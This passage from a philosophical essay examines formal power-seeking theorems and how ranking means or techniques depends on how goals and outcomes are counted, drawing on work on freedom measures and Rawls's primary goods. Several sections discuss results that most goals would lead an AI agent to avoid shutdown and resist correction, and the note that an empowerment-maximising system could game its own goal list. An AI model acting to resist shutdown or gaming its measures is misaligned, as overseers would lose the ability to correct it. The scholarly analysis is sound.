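The second main result is for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, which corresponds to γ = 1. If such an agent could settle permanently in any of three or more states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it best not to settle there. Since an agent cannot leave a terminal state, most reward functions also make it best not to enter one. Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which is why the theorem has been applied to whether AI systems would resist being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other lasting patterns. Staying alive is optimal for most ways of rewarding the screens, most of which are unrelated to the game's score.

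Turner's blog post gives a smaller example from noughts and crosses, with random rewards on the final boards and a fixed opponent. At one point in the game, five moves end it at once, while a sixth leaves five other endings open. Each of the ten endings is equally likely to be the best. For a patient player, the sixth move therefore has a 50 percent chance of being optimal, compared with 10 percent for each of the others.

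These theorems need exact symmetries. Suppose that in the right-hand room the move between the two positions fails one time in a hundred. This would make hardly any goal much harder to achieve, but the room no longer contains a perfect copy of the left-hand one, so the first theorem does not apply. Turner and colleagues say that such irregular randomness makes the condition hard to meet, and they hope for later results about "almost similar" sets of options. The requirement that the two parts of the environment be separate can also fail. Driving to the nearest airport is a good first move for someone who has to reach a random point on Earth quickly but, according to the blog post, not for someone who owns a private jet that can take off from anywhere. The post's other example is money, which would do little for a person living alone near Alpha Centauri. How useful a means is for most goals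 depends on what else is in the environment, including the agent's other means.

A state with more POWER can also be the wrong place to go for most goals. Turner and colleagues give a case in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. A row of three rooms, A, B and C, has the same values. One-way doors lead from A to B and from B to C, and the agent can enter at A or B and stay in any room as long as it likes. The rooms' rewards are again independent and uniform, and the agent is very patient. Entering at A leaves all three rooms available, which gives 3/4, while entering at B leaves two, which gives 2/3. But A is the best room for only a third of reward functions. When B or C is best, going through A wastes a step.

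Two thirds of the goals lose a little by entering at A, while the other third make a permanent gain. A therefore has the higher average across goals, even though B is better for most of them. Averaging over goals and counting them also gave different answers about the seeds.

### Resources, imperfect choosers and trained agents

POWER's definition does not refer to money, energy or tools, but an older model, from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), does include resources. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state, and gives the agent a stock of resources that determines which actions it can take in each region. The agent's utility is the sum of how much it values the final state of each region. Resources include technology. For instance, a machine that turns ore into steel would be a resource that gives its owner an extra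 action, one that uses up ore and yields steel.

The theorems concern whether an agent will take resources from a region it does not care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in a region that may need resources to start but returns them all and produces more, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them. If a cheap lunch uses only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, then some optimal plan takes resources from that region. If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without any outside help, then every optimal plan does so. A third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, provided that the region matters less to it than what it stands to gain elsewhere.

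Their "Bit Universe" is an example of this. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants ones in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit destroys it and yields a unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses a unit. Suppose the agent cares about a region containing 1, 1, 0, 0 and is indifferent to a second region of four bits. Without touching the second region, it can get at most three ones, by burning one of its own zeros and using the energy to change the other. By burning two bits in the second region, it can get four. Even if it valued the second region somewhat, it would still burn bits there as long as the most it could lose was worth less than 1.

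The blog post objects that this model assumes utility depends on "resources" without explaining what resources are or why utility should depend on them. In the model, utility actually depends on the states of regions, and resources only determine which actions are available. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares do begin with a list of resources, whereas Turner and colleagues begin with bare states. The model also assumes free disposal, so having an additional machine can never make an agent worse off. This is another case of dominance, and it does not cover replacing one machine with another.

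*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops Turner's earlier assumption that the agent chooses optimally and assumes retargetability instead. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if any settings that make it choose from the first set can be reshuffled so that it chooses from the second. Suppose that Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and that he values these at 10, 5 and 0, so he chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes him choose the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple makes him choose the apple. Since these two swaps give different results, at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death. In general, n suitable reshufflings give a majority of at least n to one.

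The same reasoning applies to some very poor decision-makers. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another picks one of the three outcomes at random. A rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

This generalisation is much better for predicting what AI systems will do, because no real system is optimal. But it is partly a step backwards for comparing means. If survival is optimal for most goals, then it is useful for most goals, but a rule that ignores its goals and ends in survival two times out of three doesn't show what survival is useful for. In Thorstad's terms, the generalisation strengthens Goal Pursuit, the claim about what agents will do, but not Goal Realization, the claim about what would help them.

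Retargetability has one advantage for a defender of technical superiority, because it is a property of a method rather than of a position. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. A learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items in the temple will train it to leave. An algorithm that can explore three rooms further will stay for the key in the first room if the key is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and leave to fetch the sword if the two values are swapped. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, probably explores well enough to be even more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms often impress people because users can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another. Retargetability thus lets us compare techniques without naming a particular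 goal, but the theorem predicts what a retargetable method will tend to do and does not show that the method is better. A user who wanted only the key would have no reason to prefer Go-Explore to any other algorithm that could reliably fetch it.

Designers do not pick goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to allow for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering only the goals under which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's learned goal may be to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. Training cannot distinguish goals that differ only over states the agent never visited, so one can still permute the rewards of those states.

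The agent is then in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose that shutting down is optimal for some goal in the set. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly, so after the swap it is better to carry on. With n such states, at least n goals favour carrying on for every one that favours shutdown, a share of at least n/(n + 1). A state counts only if the agent is patient enough for repeated visits to be worth more than one undiscounted visit. For a state that takes three steps to reach and in which the agent can then stay, γ²/(1 − γ) must be above 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.62.

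The proof also assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that every goal in the set is equally likely, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the new situation leads to no state the agent saw in training. The last assumption matters most for the wider argument. Evidence about what an agent or a person wants narrows the range of ends, and the majority result still holds only because this evidence covers none of the outcomes at stake. When people's known wishes do concern those outcomes, one can no longer swap the outcomes freely, and the theorem gives no majority.

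In the abstract of his dissertation, Turner (2022) argued that most goals conflict with human ones, and that an agent "would very probably resist correction". He later became doubtful about applying the early results to AI. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of his blog post, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward during training changes the network's parameters, and that the resulting network does not necessarily have reward as its goal.

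This reservation only slightly weakens the claim about technique, because in that claim the reward functions represent whatever people happen to want, and those wants need not come from training.

### From positions to techniques

A related objection of Thorstad's does apply here. He imagines an agent in the two-room environment that values shutdown at 3, the positions in the left-hand room at 2 and those in the right-hand room at 1. Most rearrangements of these values favour staying on, but the agent will shut down because it acts on its own values. He adds that the agent need not have these values by luck. He also shows that if a large network of harmless states replaced the single shutdown state, most rearrangements would favour shutdown instead. Similarly, if a person choosing between two means already knows what she wants, she learns very little from the fact that one of them suits most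 rearrangements of her goals. That fact matters more to someone who has to choose before knowing which goals the means will serve, and then only if the rearrangements are about equally likely.

The theorems also compare positions within one environment, with the same rules. One can represent a technique as part of a position, with one state for owning machine A and another for owning machine B. But Turner and colleagues prove that if the owner of either machine can exchange it for the other in a single step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So for a patient agent, with γ close to 1, owning the better machine gives hardly any more POWER in this case, even if that machine is much better.

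POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to make the best of its position, and technique is largely that knowledge. Turner and colleagues point out that anyone could follow a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win. They also describe an environment with two branches. The first leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of those each require one particular action hidden among an astronomical number of useless ones. The second branch has more POWER, but any agent that learns by trial and error will do better in the first.

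They therefore define a second version of the measure, which uses the best policy the agent knows. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, the starting state scores 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that has found the three easy outcomes and 5/6 for one that knows all five. This comes closer to comparing techniques, since the position stays the same and only the know-how changes. But the average still requires a distribution of goals, and the theorems about relabelled copies concern what the environment makes possible, whether or not the agent knows about it.

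Suppose a workshop can make chairs, tables or shelves, a factory can make bottles or jars, and each finishes one item per step. The workshop's options contain a relabelled copy of the factory's. If a patient owner values all five products differently, the workshop makes the favourite in three-fifths of the ways of reassigning those values among the products. In this sense the workshop is better for most ends, although it is no use to someone who needs bottles. If the workshop instead takes two steps per item, it is still more versatile but is now slower than the factory. Neither one's options then contain a relabelled copy of the other's, so the theorems cannot be used to rank them.

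## How the counting of ends and outcomes decides the result

The workshop makes its owner's favourite product in three-fifths of the reassignments because it makes three of the five products on the list. Suppose the factory has always made its bottles in four colours, and somebody now lists each colour as a separate product. The factory then makes five of the eight products and suits five-eighths of the reassigned goals, up from two-fifths, although neither building has changed. A claim about most ends therefore depends on how much weight each goal gets and on which differences between outcomes the list records. If people settle those questions by asking what matters to them, they are still choosing ends.

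### Weighting the goals

Turner and colleagues accept that the shutdown state has the most POWER if every goal rewards only shutdown. In their example with the two rooms, a much less extreme distribution has a similar effect. If one goal in seven gives a reward of 1 for shutdown and nothing for any other state, while the rest have independent rewards between 0 and 1, as before, then the shutdown state and the lower position of the right-hand room both have a POWER of 4/7. With any larger share of shutdown-only goals, the shutdown state has more POWER than that position.

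Taking a vote among relabelled goals avoids picking one distribution, but it gives each relabelling one vote. This is a version of the principle of indifference, the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. Its well-known weakness is that its answers change with the list of possibilities. A person who knows nothing about a car's colour could give red a probability of 1/2, because the car is either red or not, or 1/10, because the maker offers ten colours. Some proposed measures of machine intelligence weight tasks by their simplicity, but that only replaces equal votes with another choice of weights.

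### Splitting one outcome into nine

Thorstad uses this weakness against the shutdown theorem. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step, but it can never leave. The states might stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. The theorem about keeping options open implies that a large enough Dreamland is optimal for at least as many relabelled goals as either room.

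Thorstad gives no figures for POWER, but they are easy to calculate. Suppose that Dreamland has nine states, that the agent can also stay where it is, and that rewards are again independent and uniform. The agent goes to the best of the nine states and stays there. The highest of nine rewards averages 9/10, so the POWER of being switched off rises from 1/2 to 9/10, well above the right-hand room's 2/3. Even three states would exceed the room's POWER, at 3/4. The share of reward functions for which switching off is a very patient agent's best first move also rises, from about a quarter to about three-quarters.

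Defenders of the theorem can respond in two ways, and Thorstad thinks both have serious drawbacks. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger just by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the dream states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but defenders who use it must give up the kind of counting that made a single shutdown state look unattractive.

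Someone who wants to measure technical superiority faces a slightly different problem. If the figure of 9/10 is right, a manufacturer can improve a machine's score by adding eight standby modes. To reject the figure, somebody has to say that the nine modes do not differ in any way that matters.

The states' rewards can also be partly shared. Suppose nine-tenths of each state's reward is common to all nine states and one-tenth is its own, with both parts uniform and independent. The POWER of Dreamland is then 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 9/10 = 0.54. If the states share the whole reward, it falls to 1/2. The nine states and the moves between them are the same in all these cases, and only the assumption about what agents want changes.

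An engineer looking for a fault may care a great deal which standby mode a machine is in, while its owner may not care at all. One possible rule is to merge two states only when no goal distinguishes between them. If the rule includes every possible goal, it merges nothing, because some goal will distinguish between any two states. If it includes only the goals people really have, one needs evidence about those goals before one can start counting.

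Another of Thorstad's examples shows the same thing in a moral setting. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would lead him to rob her, so half of the relabellings favour helping. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 reduces that share to a quarter. Yet the added options do not make him any more likely to harm her.

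### The same dispute about freedom

Philosophers and economists had already met this problem when they tried to measure freedom. In his 1979 essay "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty", the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but probably had fewer traffic lights per head. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, but nearly all of them had to stop at red lights, so British traffic lights might well have blocked more individual acts than the Albanian ban did. Taylor thought it absurd to conclude that Albania was freer. He argued that restrictions on religion count for more because religion matters more to people, and that nobody can compare freedom without judging how much the restricted activities matter.

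The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 1990 how little it takes to be committed to bare counting. They considered rankings of menus by the freedom of choice they offer, and imposed three conditions:

- Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- A menu of two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing it from both.

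The only ranking that satisfies all three conditions is by number of items. A traveller who can go only by train and another who can go only by blue car are equally free by the first condition. Adding a red car to both menus leaves them equal, so a choice between a train and a red car offers as much freedom as a choice between a blue car and a red one. Swapping items one at a time in this way makes all menus of the same size equal, and the second condition then puts larger menus above smaller ones. Most people would say that the traveller with the train and the red car has more freedom, because they judge two cars of different colours to be more alike than a car and a train. The conditions don't allow that judgement to affect the ranking.

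In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter defended measuring freedom without value judgements. He held that freedom is worth having apart from the particular things it allows people to do, partly because they do not know what they will come to want. He argued that Taylor's comparison leaves out most of what the Albanian government prevented, and that a full count would favour Britain. To answer the problem of splitting, Carter measured actions by their extent in space and time, and considered which of them a person could perform in combination. Dividing one action into nine then adds nothing to the total.

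Carter's proposal would deal with Dreamland, because the electrical differences between nine standby modes take up hardly any space. It also settles how to count without consulting anyone's ends. But physical extent is a poor guide to usefulness. Two marked ballot papers may differ only in the position of a pencil cross, yet that difference can matter more than several tonnes between two heaps of gravel. Carter did not offer his account of freedom as a measure of usefulness, so this is not an objection to it. But someone who wants to rank techniques this way would still have to show that physical extent helps people to get what they want.

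Tarsney starts from an idea much like the first of Pattanaik and Xu's conditions. He argues that a measure of power meant to predict what agents with unknown goals will do should not depend on which particular outcomes an agent can bring about, so two option sets that differ only by relabelling give equal power. He then proves that if one option set contains a relabelled copy of another, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the first set as the second. The agent need not be more likely to choose the first set, even when that set is larger. In his example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Everyone who prefers the first outcome to the second goes up and everyone with the opposite preference goes down, so the extra lottery on the lower branch doesn't change who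 goes down.

### Two powers that no neutral count can rank

Even if everybody agreed on the list of outcomes, Tarsney shows that no complete ranking could be right for all neutral distributions of goals. His proof works for any list of at least three outcomes. With ten, the two positions are as follows:

- Ruling one out: the agent excludes one outcome, and each of the other nine then has a probability of 1/9.
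- Favouring one: the agent picks one outcome, which gets a probability of 1/4, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/12.

An agent that is easy to please values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. If it can rule out the bad outcome, it is certain of a good one, so its expected utility is 1. If it can only favour a good outcome, the bad one still happens one time in twelve, so its expected utility is 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. Its expected utility is 1/9 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/4 if it favours the good one.

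Agents between these extremes divide in a regular way.

| Outcomes valued at 1, out of ten | Ruling one out | Favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Tarsney calls a distribution of utility functions symmetric if every way of reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes is equally likely. A population of agents that are all easy to please, each with a randomly chosen bad outcome, is symmetric, and so is a population of agents that are all hard to please. He also requires that a distribution give some probability to every range of utility functions and none to agents with no preferences. The two populations exclude almost all utility functions, but a distribution can come as close as we like to either one while leaving a little probability for all other goals.

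A complete ranking must put ruling out at least as high as favouring, or the other way round. If it puts ruling out at least as high, it is wrong about a population in which nearly everyone is hard to please, because nearly all of them will choose to favour. If it puts favouring at least as high, it is wrong about a population in which nearly everyone is easy to please. A tie also fails, because it implies that random agents are equally likely to choose either, which is false of both populations.

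A vote among relabelled goals cannot settle the matter either. Both powers apply in the same way to all ten outcomes, so relabelling an agent's goal never changes which power suits it better. Ruling out is better for all ten relabellings of the easily pleased agent's goal, and favouring is better for all ten relabellings of the other agent's goal.

A single number can rank the two. Tarsney considers the highest probability that an agent can give to an event, averaged over all events, where an event is any set of outcomes. With ten outcomes there are 1,024 events, and the average is 0.56 for ruling out and 0.58 for favouring. Drawing utilities independently from a uniform distribution gives the same order, with average expected utilities of 0.55 and 0.57. Although both measures look impartial, their ranking is wrong for everyone who is content with most outcomes and only wants to avoid a disaster.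 Tarsney adds that people whose utilities mostly cluster together, with a few outliers, want control over the outliers, while people who see half of the outcomes as good and half as bad mainly want to end up in the good half.

A sprinkler system rules out one bad outcome, and a research laboratory makes a few very good ones more likely. Which of the two is more powerful depends on how many of the possible futures people would be happy with.

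Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, since no position can be better for any end. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes only slightly when the available lotteries change slightly. Suppose an agent can give any one of the ten outcomes a probability of 0.99, with the rest shared equally among the other nine. The agent that is hard to please then has a 0.99 chance of a satisfactory outcome, compared with 0.11 from ruling an outcome out. The agent that is easy to please has a 0.999 chance, compared with 1. Strictly speaking, the two positions are still unranked, but nearly absolute power raises the first agent's chance by 0.88 and lowers the second's by only about 0.001.

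The exception covers few comparisons between ordinary techniques, and it too depends on the list of outcomes. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them would get whatever toppings he asked for. Each friend has absolute power if the outcomes are just sets of toppings, but none does if they also include whether the pizza arrives hot. Tarsney says that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

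### Desires drawn at random

Gallow draws an agent's desires at random from all possible desires, rather than counting relabellings, and asks what the agent would do. A draw is random in his sense if it meets three conditions. First, the agent's desires are on average equally well satisfied in every possible world. Second, their satisfaction in a world is as likely to be above this average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Third, how much the agent values one world gives no information about how much it values another. The independent uniform rewards in the two-room example meet all three conditions.

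Under these conditions, for any two fixed acts in a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which every world that was above the average is equally far below it, and vice versa. An agent that prefers one act under the original desires would prefer the other under the mirror image. The two acts also have the same average value. One act can have an advantage only when there are more than two acts or when the agent has choices to make later.

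In those cases, Gallow finds three biases:

- Towards acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by the square root of the sum of an act's squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain result, 0.71 for the toss of a coin and 0.5 for four equally likely results. If desires are normally distributed, the value of a more certain act varies more from one set of desires to another, and so it more often comes out on top. In an illustration with three acts, the chances of being best are 38, 33 and 29 percent.
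- Towards keeping one's desires. Suppose that an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. Keeping them leads to the better of two results and changing them leads to one fixed result. If all three results have the same distribution of values, the agent does better to keep its desires two times out of three.
- Towards acts that allow more choices later. An agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends once it takes one. If there are five prizes, today's is the best only one time in five.

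The first of these biases favours more certain acts only in the sense that they are more likely to come first. They are also more likely to come last, for the same reason, and their average value is no higher than that of other acts. The biases also don't match the usual list of useful means. Gallow points out that an agent which improves its own mind does not know what it will then choose, so the improvement may leave more to chance. A bias towards more choices need not favour survival. If playing it safe ends the game, but surviving a round of Russian roulette allows another choice, random desires will often favour the roulette. He concludes that random desires are not in general more likely than not to favour acquiring resources or developing technology.

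Critics have complained that none of his models contains an action, such as improving one's technology, whose purpose is to put the agent in a better position later. Suppose there are ten plans, each certain to produce a different result. In two of them the agent starts work at once, and in the other eight it first builds a better tool. Any plan is as likely to beat any other as to lose to it, just as the theorem requires. But there is an eight in ten chance that the best plan begins with building the tool. So the theorem is correct and compatible with the critics' claim that better tools are useful for most goals. The example also illustrates the bias towards acts that allow more choices.

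A better tool may instead produce the same results more reliably, as toolkit A did. A was better than toolkit B for everyone who was not indifferent, but only because the list of outcomes left out which toolkit the agent used. In the "grand world" decisions that Gallow prefers, each outcome includes the toolkit used, so there are six outcomes. If the agent's desires for them are independent and normally distributed, A is the better choice for only about 61 percent of desires, even though the toolkits are the same as before.

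The independence condition causes most of that fall, and critics have objected to it as well. Someone who wants a house warmed by one boiler will usually also want it warmed by another. The more that desires for similar outcomes agree, the closer the figure gets to 100 percent again. This correction is reasonable, but it requires knowing which outcomes people regard as similar. Gallow also says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so an overall ranking would need a distribution of situations as well as one of desires.

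### Adding up ability across goals

One way to try to avoid weighting goals is to use a measure that leaves them out, such as empowerment, which comes from information theory. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about later states. When each action has a certain outcome, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. Turner and colleagues object that it requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and that in some environments it rises and falls forever as that number alternates between odd and even. Splitting states also raises empowerment. One step ahead, the nine states of Dreamland give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and the two positions in the right-hand room give 1 bit.

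Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) write in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an AI assistant trying to maximise its user's empowerment may prefer an interface that lets her influence endless details that serve none of her possible goals to one that lets her attain all of them. Taylor's complaint about traffic lights is essentially the same.

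The most careful attempt to put goals back in without favouring any of them comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want AI systems to increase people's power without having to guess what each person wants. A goal, for them, is a set of states in which a person would count it as attained. Her ability with respect to a goal is the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. To combine these abilities into one number, they propose seven axioms:

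- Power depends only on how attainable the goals are, whichever goals they may be.
- Greater ability to attain any goal means more power.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations makes no difference to which situation gives more power.
- Adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- Moving ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
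- Discounting all abilities by the same factor leaves the ranking of situations unchanged.
- When two parts of life do not affect each other, and each goal combines one from each part, power in the two parts adds up.

The first four axioms imply that power is an increasing function of a sum, in which each goal contributes an amount that depends only on how attainable it is. The fifth makes that amount grow faster than ability itself. The sixth means that it must be the ability raised to some power ζ greater than 1, and the seventh turns the sum into a logarithm. If C is the ability to attain goal g, the result is

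I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty then has log₂ k bits of power. If she can choose between two certain results, she has 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, she has a 50% chance of attaining any one of the four different results, and she has 0 bits.

When every goal is either certain to be achieved or impossible, Heitzig and Potham's measure of power is equivalent to Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, applied to goals and expressed in bits. It improves on counting because it takes reliability into account, including people's own mistakes. For example, if someone picks the item she intended from a menu of two 95 percent of the time, and makes more mistakes as the menu gets longer, her power in the model is greatest with a menu of 18 items and then declines.

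The axioms specify how to add up abilities but not which goals to include, except that every state must belong to at least one included goal. The choice of goals can reverse a ranking, as the two powers from Tarsney's proof show. To keep the arithmetic simple, the figures below leave out the discount for delay and any goal already attained at the start, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do.

| Goals on the list | Ruling one out | Favouring one |
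|---|---|---|
| Ten goals of the form "this outcome" | −3.02 bits | −0.68 bits |
| Ten goals of the form "anything but this outcome" | 3.32 bits | 3.07 bits |

Each list has ten goals and covers all ten outcomes equally. The first describes people who are hard to please and the second people who are easy to please, so the choice of list determines the winner.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that the list of goals can distort the result, because some goals may come in many more variants than others and some may be much broader. They suggest treating each state in the AI system's model of the world as a goal, which makes a separate list unnecessary. But somebody still has to decide how finely the model divides the world, and Dreamland again offers more than the room. Heitzig and Potham also hope to derive goals from what large language models have learned about the aims people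 generally have. That would be a sensible way to stop standby modes from counting as much as food or shelter, and it would work because it uses information about people's ends.

The choice of list is also open to abuse. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system might end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of the world or set of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how an AI system that maximises such a measure can game the choice of its own goals. A manufacturer could likewise game a comparison with a rival's products if it helped to draw up the list.

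## Ends that money and power serve badly

Considering only the ends people actually have would keep standby modes and coloured bottles from distorting the count. But all-purpose means might serve some of those ends much better than others. Political philosophers have argued about this since the early 1970s, because John Rawls based a theory of justice on goods he took to be useful to everybody.

### Rawls's primary goods

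In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own class, talents or idea of a good life. People who do not know what they want might seem to have no basis for choosing. Rawls answered that there are some things a rational person wants whatever else he wants, and would rather have more of than less. He called them primary goods. Nature provides some, such as health and intelligence, and institutions distribute the rest. In a later essay, *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), he put those that depend on institutions under five headings:

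- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and of association
- freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation
- the powers that go with positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that people normally need for a lively sense of their own worth

Rawls's choosers are in much the same position as someone who has to rank techniques without knowing what people will use them for. The philosopher János Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out how strong an assumption they need. Maximising primary goods is always rational only if nobody, once the veil lifts, turns out to have an end that conflicts with having more of them and matters more to her. The choosers cannot check for exceptions, since the veil hides the information they would need. (They must also agree on how to weigh the five kinds of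 goods against each other, which is a separate problem.)

In 1973, two critics found an individualistic bias in Rawls's list of primary goods. Thomas Nagel, in his review "Rawls on Justice", argued that these goods are useful for many individual plans of life but less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, described a socialist influenced by the young Marx, who believes that people realise themselves through their work and that wealth beyond a modest amount gets in the way.

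Kis develops the objection by comparing two societies that both respect basic rights. In the individualist one, people own property privately, trade with strangers, and join or leave associations as they please. In the communalist one, relatives and neighbours have overlapping claims on the same resources and owe each other help of no fixed amount, and people spend their lives in the groups they were born into. A large income is worth more in the individualist society because more things have a price there. The two societies also differ about self-respect. Rawls thought that people get much of theirs from associations they freely join. A communalist may think that self-respect properly comes from belonging and tradition, in which case she and Rawls disagree about what this primary good is.

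In 1975 Allen Buchanan defended Rawls by arguing that people can be wrong about what is worth wanting. A rational person knows she may revise her ends, so she has reason to want means, such as wealth, that are flexible enough to serve whatever she comes to want. Kis replies with the example of an ascetic who thinks that, with so much misery in the world, the only life worth living is one of hard work in which he gives away everything beyond bare subsistence. He admits he may become a hedonist in old age, but if he saves for that, he is no longer living by his present convictions.

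Kis also cites Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He expects to be a conservative by then, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he cannot revoke without his wife's consent. Keeping the estates would endanger his present ends because he could so easily use them for his later ones. Flexible means are valuable to someone who expects her ends to become wiser, but much less so to someone who expects them to become corrupted.

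In another defence, Will Kymlicka argued in 1989 that if communal ways of life are expensive in a liberal society, this is because too few people freely choose to join them, and it does not show that the goods are biased. Kis answers that markets can displace communal life without anybody choosing that result. Suppose that households with a good harvest have always given their surplus to those with a bad one. One year, many of them sell part of it instead, each expecting the others to go on giving. Households with a bad harvest now have to borrow, and in later years they have debts to repay and nothing to give. The system of gifts collapses and nobody can live by mutual aid any more, although each household that sold was only taking up a new option that looked like an improvement.

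### A list for citizens

In the 1982 essay, Rawls admitted that his book had been ambiguous about whether social theory alone could determine the list of primary goods or whether the list depended on a conception of the person. He now took the second view. He assumed that citizens have two "highest-order interests", one in developing and using a sense of justice and the other in being able to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Primary goods are what citizens with these interests need. Freedom of thought, for instance, is on the list because people need it to work out what they want. Rawls denied that one could draw up the list by surveying people's final ends and asking which means they require, since people may share few final ends, if any.

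This reply excludes some awkward ends. Rawls says that it is neither possible nor desirable to help everyone advance their ends whatever they are, because some people may want to oppress others for its own sake. He also considers two people with the same income, one content with milk, bread and beans and the other distraught without expensive wines. He holds citizens responsible for their tastes and expects them to adjust their ends to the share of primary goods they are likely to get. That expectation makes the goods look more neutral than they are, because money will serve people's remaining ends if they have already limited those ends to what it can buy.

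A Catholic and an atheist could both accept Rawls's new list of primary goods without agreeing on how to live. But the list depends on two ends that Rawls attributes to both of them, and someone who thinks that people ought not to revise their inherited way of life has little reason to accept it. The list is therefore no longer independent of ends in the way that a general ranking of techniques would require. This does little harm to Rawls's own theory, because he wanted a public standard for claims of justice among people who share an ideal of citizenship. He says it is "another matter entirely" whether primary goods suit other comparisons. Someone who ranks seeds or power stations by how well they supply primary goods needs a further argument that these are the right things to count.

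### Better technology for whom?

Bostrom makes a similar concession when he says that a technology must be judged by some specified agent's final values. He counts "technological perfection" as a convergent goal only under this rule, because of cases like that of the handloom weavers and the mechanised looms. He observes that people who are confident that a new technology is superior are often dismayed when others resist it, but that the resistance need not come from ignorance or irrationality.

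This qualification makes the thesis defensible but useless for ranking looms. Mill owners and weavers both want better technology, but they judge it by different standards, and there may be no loom that satisfies both.

Some weavers may object to the new looms even if, as an economist might reply, the looms produce enough extra cloth to compensate them. Suppose a loom adds 30 shillings a week to an owner's income and takes 20 from a weaver's. If the owner pays the weaver 25, each is 5 shillings better off, and a weaver who works only for money should welcome the loom. One who values his craft or likes working at home may still object, because 25 shillings can't buy back a trade that no longer exists. If the owner could pay but doesn't, the weaver is still 20 shillings a week worse off.

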